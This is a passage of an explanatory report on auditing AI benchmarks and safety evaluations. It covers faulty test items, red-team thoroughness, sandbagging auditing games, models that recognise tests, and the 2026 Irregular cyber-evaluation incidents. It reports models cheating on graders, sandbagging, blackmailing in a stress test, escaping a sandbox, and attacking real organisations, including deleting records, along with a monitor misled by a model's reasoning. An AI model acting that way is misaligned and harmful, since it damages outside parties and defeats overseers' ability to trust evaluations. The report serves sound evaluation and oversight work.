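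Retrieving an answer doesn't prove that a model needed it. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus's 87.1% score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently pass most of those tasks another way, perhaps from memory. With access blocked, it still passed 534 tasks (73.0%). The engineers called all but 482 tasks broken, so at least 52 of those passes were on tasks they called broken. Lenient tests could explain all of these passes if there were only 52, but Opus would then have to have solved every sound task, which is unlikely.

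Better tools around the model also raised scores. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with OpenAI's own coding program than with a plain command line, although newer models gained less. The 23.3% at launch was GPT-5's score in Scale's standard setup, so some of the rise to 80.3% may have come from the tools, and the two scores cannot be used to measure how much coding ability improved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions.

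A buyer can use the same arithmetic on its own tasks. If experts judge that 20% of the tasks in a set cannot be passed without cheating and a model scores 90%, either the experts are wrong about many of those tasks or the model cheated on some of them. Someone should read the model's passing attempts at those tasks before anyone reports the score.

### Wrong answers in mathematics and science

Some graders only compare a response with a stored answer, so a mistake in the stored answer makes every correct attempt fail. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* recorded 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together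 42% of the original 350.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying Epoch's own summary, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings of models broadly similar. A customer choosing between two models might therefore have lost little by using the old version. But a developer measuring how much mathematics a model could do would have underestimated it, and one that trained on such problems would have penalised right answers.

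The way questions were selected for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, probably made errors more common. Its makers designed it so that the leading models of the time would fail (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the selection keeps the other 190. Models almost never match a wrong key, so the selection also keeps all 50 faulty questions. This alone raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. A buyer creates the same problem by paying vendors a bonus for tasks that models fail.

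The research company FutureHouse used its literature-search agent and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's makers also looked for errors after release, and Scale AI announced a bounty for reports of serious ones.

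In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a broader check. Outside experts judged every question and answer, the researchers ran several models eight times on each question, and in-house experts made the decision. They accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, repaired another 1,143 using proposals from two independent teams, and could not settle the remaining 689. The experts recorded ambiguous wording, notation errors and faulty worked solutions as well as wrong answers, so not all of the 1,143 repaired questions had a wrong answer.

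Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on the verified version, and 30–40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues also found a strong link between errors in a question and the models' confidence in their answers. A buyer can use this link to decide what to check first. If three models from different developers confidently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, an expert should check the key, although the models may share a mistake.

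### How to score cheating

Even when everyone agrees on what happened in each attempt, the result can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. The nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer, and in others it designed its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

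METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it could also leave them out or count them as successes. The table applies each of these three rules to ten invented attempts (4 honest passes, 3 failures and 3 cheats), then gives METR's estimates for the model.

| Treatment of cheating | Pass rate in the invented example | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
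| Left out | 57% | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | 70% | Over 270 hours |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, though they are based on the same transcripts. One reason is that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few disputed attempts can change the estimate substantially. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

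Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it had to work honestly. Counting it as success measures the model's ability to satisfy the grader. Excluding cheating attempts can bias the results, because models may cheat mainly on the tasks they find hardest. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. A buyer should choose the main rule before the first run and also ask for the results under the other two. The choice hardly matters if the three results are close, but a buyer whose results differ as much as METR's needs better tasks.

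METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. The contract should therefore specify the exact wording and state what counts as cheating, since searching the web, for example, may be part of one task but against the rules in another.

### Who should audit

The vendor knows its tasks best and can fix faults most cheaply, but it loses money when the buyer rejects tasks. The buyer's team may be under pressure to start a training run. If the team is testing its own model, it also has more reason to investigate suspicious failures than suspicious passes.

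OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench Verified focused on faults that made models look worse. The 2024 reviewers rated whether tests rejected valid solutions, but could report tests that were easy to game only in an open comment field. The 2026 reviewers looked at problems that o3 often failed. OpenAI had a safety reason for this focus, since underestimating a model could hide a dangerous ability. It also published evidence that its own model's score was inflated. But neither audit could estimate how often the tests accepted bad work. The SWE-bench Pro audit did count lenient tests, and its results show why that estimate matters.

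Competing companies may be more eager to find faults, though they also have products to promote. Jain's report recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own, but its findings are more credible because Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest drop of any model tested on SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues claim that Cognition's benchmark beats SWE-bench Pro by 81%, but they describe this in one place as a lower false-positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. Cognition does not plan to release the tasks, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

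Independent evaluators also work under constraints. Epoch AI published the faults in its own benchmark, but OpenAI funded that benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

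Because every party has its own interests, the buyer can divide the checking among several. The vendor runs the checks that take little effort on every task and gives the buyer the records. Buyer staff who are not responsible for the training deadline repeat some of those checks, using wrong solutions the vendor has never seen. For a benchmark that will inform a safety decision, the buyer also pays an outside auditor a fixed fee, whatever the result, and lets the auditor publish the findings for each task.

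The auditor should draw tasks at random, including ones that models pass easily. If 18 of 60 random tasks are faulty, the estimated fault rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 43%. If five engineers each spend two hours on every sampled task, at $100 an hour, the audit costs $60,000. That adds about 2% to the $2.9 million the buyer would otherwise spend on the order of 1,000 tasks, at $500 per task plus $2,400 per task for computing.

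## Judging how thorough a red-teaming or safety evaluation was

When a red team reports that it found no serious flaws, this could mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak. The buyer has no quick way to tell which, whereas an auditor who suspects a faulty grader can give it a wrong answer and see whether it accepts it.

### What the report should contain

Suppose a developer asks two vendors whether fraudsters could get help from its new model. Both say they found no way to make it help, but the rest of their reports differ:

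| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might do what harm, and with what means) | A person without technical skills who wants to trick bank customers | "Malicious users" |
| Coverage | 12 types of fraud in four languages, in single questions and long conversations | 200 single questions in English |
| Hours and skill | 320 hours by four people, two of them former fraud investigators | Two days by "our expert team" |
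| Model version and access | The version due for release, with its safety filters on and off | The previous version, through the public website |
| Elicitation | 50 attempts at each approach, with the tools the public will have | One attempt at each question, without tools |
| Stopping rule | 320 hours, fixed in advance | Not stated |
| Transcripts | All of them, in a secure folder | Six examples |
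| Negative results | Every approach that failed, and two that the team had no time to try | None |

Vendor A may have missed something, but the developer can see what it tested. Vendor B's report contains little information about the model that the developer is about to release.

Relying on single questions is a common weakness in these evaluations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a request at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context.

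The number of attempts matters because a model doesn't always give the same answer. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, vendor B, which tries it once, will miss it 99% of the time. Vendor A will still miss it about 60% of the time, and would need around 300 attempts to reduce that to 5%. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of attempts. Better tools can also change the result. They raised GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro, and a test for a dangerous ability could underestimate what a model can do without them.

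The stopping rule helps the buyer interpret the number of flaws found. A team that finds 14 flaws in its first 80 hours, 5 in the next 80 and 1 in the last 80 is probably running out of ideas, although another team might have different ones. If the report gives only the total of 20 flaws in 240 hours, the buyer can't tell whether the search had slowed in this way or was still finding a flaw every 12 hours when the money ran out.

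Even a good report goes out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists events that could justify a new test after release, such as a significant model update, a new tool like web search, or outside research that lets users get new abilities from the model.

Transcripts show whether the evaluation worked as described. UK Government BEIS's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who submit an evaluation to provide a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one task. They must also run the evaluation on a leading model and manually check the logs for broken tools and other faults that could lower the model's score. One completed task shows only that the evaluation can work, so a buyer should ask for more evidence.

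AI reviewers can help with long transcripts, but they make mistakes here too. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that investigators of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, used other AI agents to look for harmful actions. The investigators acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

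A vendor may have a good reason to withhold some transcripts. If the developer trains its next model on the test questions, the vendor can't use them again. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators need secrecy to protect their tests, just as developers need it to protect their systems. One compromise is to let a third party read a random sample of the withheld transcripts.

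### Planting known flaws

A buyer can measure a red team's skill by planting known flaws for it to find. For example, the buyer trains 20 flaws into copies of the model, doesn't tell the team what they are or how many there are, and counts how many it reports. If the team finds 12, its estimated detection rate for flaws of that kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

If the team also finds 15 flaws that nobody planted, and these are as hard to find as the planted ones, the model probably has about 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 real flaws, 10 of them still unknown. The interval for the detection rate gives a range of 19 to 42 real flaws. The detection rate also helps interpret a report that found nothing. In the earlier example of a model with a 50% chance of a dangerous flaw, such a report from this team would lower that chance to about 29%.

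Estimates based on planted flaws are reliable only to the extent that those flaws resemble real ones. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than flaws nobody has imagined. The buyer should therefore plant several kinds of flaw and report the detection rate for each. A team that finds all 10 crude flaws and 2 of 10 subtle ones has a 60% detection rate overall, but if it reports no real flaws, that is only weak evidence that there are no subtle ones.

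Researchers call an exercise of this kind an auditing game. In March 2025, Anthropic described one in which it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not. This suggests that access matters, although one team's failure could also be due to skill or luck.

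The game used only one model, which was flawed, so it could not measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm about a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included sound models. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. A red team of three or four people prepared five models for the main game, two of which underperformed on some tests. A secret password raised each sandbagger's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, which proved that the model had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag but could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

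The investigating team, also of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. Declaring all five innocent, with no investigation, would have got three right. In an easier practice game, with 40 person-hours, the team had also missed one of two sandbaggers.

Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate, because they studied only ten models and had one investigating team. They also deliberately trained the models to sandbag, which may make them harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. Still, the game shows why a buyer should count false alarms as well as missed flaws. If a vendor reports 30 flaws and the buyer's staff can reproduce only 10, that is evidence about the quality of the vendor's work.

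### Comparing two independent teams

A buyer that can't plant flaws can hire two teams to search the same model separately and count the flaws that both find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 30 flaws, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60. The capture–recapture formula is:

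estimated total = flaws found by A × flaws found by B ÷ flaws found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 18 unfound. A standard correction for small numbers gives a 95% interval of about 49 to 84 for the total number of flaws.

The estimate assumes that each team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other team finds it. Teams with similar methods break this assumption because both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws, each of which either team finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which they find 15% of the time. Each team will find about 24 flaws, with about 17 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 34. Together the teams will have found about 31, so they will appear nearly finished when about 29 of the 60 flaws remain.

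The formula can't reveal a blind spot that the teams share. Suppose both teams in the first example test only in English, and another 40 flaws appear only in Swahili. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100.

The buyer should therefore give both teams the same scope but choose people with different backgrounds and methods. Two teams that generate their attacks with the same AI model may miss many of the same problems. If the buyer divides the scope so that one team searches for fraud and the other for weapons, their lists won't overlap and the formula will give no estimate.

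The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw. If the person comparing the lists counts 4 of the 12 shared flaws as separate because the teams described them differently, the estimate rises from 60 to 90. The buyer should write the rule for matching flaws before seeing either list.

### Repeating part of the evaluation

A buyer who can't afford to repeat the whole evaluation can have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of it. The sample should include tests that found nothing, to check whether another search would also find nothing. Suppose the first evaluator ran 300 scenarios without finding a flaw, and the second finds flaws in 6 of the 30 it repeats. The second evaluator would probably find flaws in about 20% of all 300 scenarios, with a 95% interval from 8% to 39%. The buyer should then pay to have more of the scenarios repeated.

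Before repeating an evaluation, the buyer should decide whether to change the evaluator, the elicitation or both. If a new team also uses more attempts and better tools, the buyer won't know whether a different result came from the team or the elicitation. It also helps to have the first team rerun some tests unchanged, to see how much the results vary by chance.

In the second phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the same team got another 80 person-hours with the same five models and could now train them, which allowed stronger elicitation. The team caught the sandbagger it had missed in the first phase, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Brief training on the test material restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the two kinds were hard to tell apart. A buyer who only wants to know what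 a model can do has less need to tell them apart, because the higher score is informative in either case.

A second evaluator can also reach a different conclusion from much the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A buyer that wants to avoid such a dispute should define the threshold before the test, as precisely as it would define an error in a batch of labels.

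### Criticism of scheming evaluations

Planted flaws and second teams are useful only if the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers have argued about this most over tests for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its users or developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI criticised many of these tests in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and leading to exaggerated claims. AISI compared them to 1970s studies whose researchers were too eager to believe that chimpanzees had learned sign language.

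In a well-known test published two months earlier, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Much of the press coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it resorted to blackmail.

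The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, replied that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had clearly presented the result as a stress test, not as normal use. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected to critics grouping his work with the rest, since AISI itself had said his 2024 paper had a strong control condition. AISI acknowledged that its criticisms did not apply to every paper, and called for better methods because it took the risk seriously.

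One transcript of blackmail is enough to show that a model can do it under some conditions, but not how often it would or why. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right question for safety is how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

A control condition helps show what caused a model's behaviour. Suppose a model sends a threatening email in 40 of 100 runs when someone plans to shut it down. If it also does so in 38 of 100 runs when nobody does, the threat of shutdown explains very little, and the model may be acting out the dramatic story that the researchers wrote. If the control figure is 2, the case that shutdown caused the behaviour is much stronger. A buyer should ask for both figures, and for the number of scenarios the vendor tried and discarded before finding one that produced the behaviour.

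The problem extends beyond scheming. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told Transformer about a review of 445 AI evaluations, which found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence supported.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In March 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, reported this problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one version of a sandbagging test, the model mentioned 33% of the time in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, according to eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test*. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned it 1% of the time or less.

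Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave figures of 1–2% for the same Claude model and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Since the rate for one model ranges from 1% to 33%, it evidently depends heavily on the test, so a buyer should compare models only on the same test. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also reported experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. These results are stronger evidence of a problem than a model's remarks about being tested, which might not have affected its behaviour.

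A model can look safer because it recognises more of its tests, even if its ordinary behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and 5% of all other runs. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 1.8%, although the rate in ordinary use is still 5%.

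The buyer should ask for separate results for runs in which the model mentioned a test and runs in which it didn't. This is only a partial remedy, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to people, giving independent evaluators meaningful access, and strengthening safeguards after release.

Researchers disagree about how much they can still learn from current tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results often provide little information about situations outside the test, but that there was fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to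 serve a long-term goal.

### Short deadlines and conflicts of interest

Evaluators often have too little time to do any of this well. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release but got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortened schedule, so readers can take it into account. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outside teams often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

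The developer sets the deadline, usually chooses the evaluator and may also pay for the evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models from inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

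On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators who have no other significant business with leading AI developers and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this kind of conflict of interest to that of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

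Refusing fees removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators may own shares in a developer or hope to work there later. A buyer should ask evaluators to disclose these interests in writing before the evaluation starts.

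Evaluators also need the right to publish unfavourable findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval of full reports.

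### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to examine models' internals as well as their answers, because a deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless throughout an evaluation. Apollo Research separately argues for outside reviews of training runs. It acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training, but says that an evaluator working with several developers can build up expertise in detecting scheming, and can inspect secret material while publishing only its conclusion.

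Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to allow such work, on different terms. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove information in limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, at the bottom, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

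OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced narrower agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
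- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

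Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

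A strong objection to narrow access is that the developer helps decide what the evaluator examines. If Apollo reports finding no attempts at subversion in the models and periods it agreed to examine, readers learn little about other models and periods. But an evaluator may still find more in four months with a narrow scope than in four days with a broad one.

An evaluator with deep access can still be unable to publish its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress would help others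 speed up too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement). The assessment began before the October agreement and is separate from it, so it doesn't show how the newer terms will work.

### Assurance levels

A common scale could help readers see how much access an evaluator had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes one with four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Brundage proposed the scale when he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The Decoder reports that level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, while level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

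The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for the most advanced AI generally. Since that is close to what evaluators already do, the baseline would mostly spread existing practice to more developers. The stricter levels are hard to put into practice. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. AI auditors have to rely on judgment because they lack the established rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can dispute the auditors' judgment and eventually develop standards.

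Her argument conflicts with McCandlish's, and some evidence probably does have to stay secret. A red team's detection rate on planted flaws usually doesn't, because it reveals little about how the developer trains its models. An assurance level describes what the auditors could see, but not how many flaws they would find, so auditors at any level should also report how many planted flaws their team found, for example 12 of 20.

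## Test environments that were wrongly configured: the Irregular evaluations of 2026

Even a skilled evaluator gets unreliable results if the test environment isn't set up as expected. In 2026, four AI developers used cybersecurity evaluations from the same vendor, Irregular, in which their models were supposed to attack invented companies inside a closed network. All four developers missed that the network was open to the internet, and in a small share of runs the models broke into real organisations.

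Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report relaying CNBC, says Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of few vendors that specialise in advanced security evaluations of AI models. The four competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, all used Irregular as a supplier.

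### What went wrong

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but machines it used were online. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection until late July.

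To measure everything the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products. The closed network was supposed to make this safe. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

Neither company has explained what it misunderstood. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the vendor's August postmortem, argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, but describes the access in these runs as unintentional. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). This account does not explain why nobody noticed the error.

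A second mistake was that Irregular invented a company name for one exercise without realising that it matched a real web domain. In four runs, Claude had difficulty reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it.

Anthropic initially reported that in these four runs the model had copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and in a third, it entered one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before its July announcement, and neither had noticed anything.

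OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had entered one real website and that Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's data. According to a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the company disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an unnamed organisation. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

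### From the first run to the last disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | First known incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic would find in July |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its past runs and stops all cyber evaluations |
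| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4–5 August | OpenAI and Meta disclose their incidents |
| August | Irregular publishes its postmortem |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a report in the *Wall Street Journal* |

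The Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic's review, began in OpenAI's internal testing, where models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an environment that was meant to be sealed. The cause was different in the Irregular evaluations, where the connection was already open.

Irregular said in September that it had told the relevant developers about the breaches in late July. That fits the accounts of OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic says it found the incidents itself and then told Irregular. Without Anthropic's review, the other three might have learned of the fault much later.

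### Which checks could have found the fault

Average scores would probably not have revealed the problem. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so even if each incident had turned a failure into a pass, the average pass rate would have risen by less than 0.01 percentage points. A task that every model failed would have been a better clue, because the simulated target might have been unreachable. Irregular has not published scores for each task, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were any such tasks.

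A delivery report would not have revealed the wrong configuration either. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations and returns the results within 48 to 72 hours, and it could truthfully have reported that every run was complete and on time. Irregular believed the environment was offline and would presumably have said so if a buyer had asked. Anthropic believed this too and told its models so.

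A network test can detect an open internet connection before a run. A program inside the environment tries to contact an outside server, and the evaluation doesn't start if the server replies. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have helped. If the connection was open throughout the affected evaluations, one properly designed test would have found it before any model attacked anyone. The companies have not said how many runs had an open connection, so a test of only a few runs might have missed it.

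Live monitoring could have stopped the attacks after they began. In an environment that is meant to be offline, any traffic to an outside address is a reason to stop the run, whether or not the model's behaviour looks malicious. Irregular argues that live monitoring is hard because models in a cyber evaluation are supposed to behave like attackers, and ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. It is right that false alarms are a problem for monitors that look for malicious behaviour. One that wrongly flagged 1% of 141,000 runs would produce 1,410 flags to investigate for a handful of real incidents.

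The argument applies better to evaluations that need the internet. OpenAI describes one, started by AISI on 25 July, that deliberately gave models internet access. Some of the models went beyond the permitted targets. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. This is evidence that monitoring can work. But the Claude runs that attacked outsiders each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so an alarm that took three days would have come after the damage.

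Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents in September. New live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but one type that reviews the reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious software, because Claude's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. A monitor of network traffic would not have that weakness.

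The evidence was in the transcripts from the start. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real. But Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, and a sample can easily miss something so rare. The July review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to review about 55,000.

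Even the full July review missed the January incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts of runs that could have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The scan and review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

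The scan found all four cases, which is encouraging, but the 95% interval for its detection rate is still 40% to 100%, and the people who designed it already knew what those four looked like. METR (2026) also reported in August that an initial scan of its own past evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Given what Anthropic's first scan missed, a buyer should treat METR's result as preliminary.

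### What the fault did to the scores

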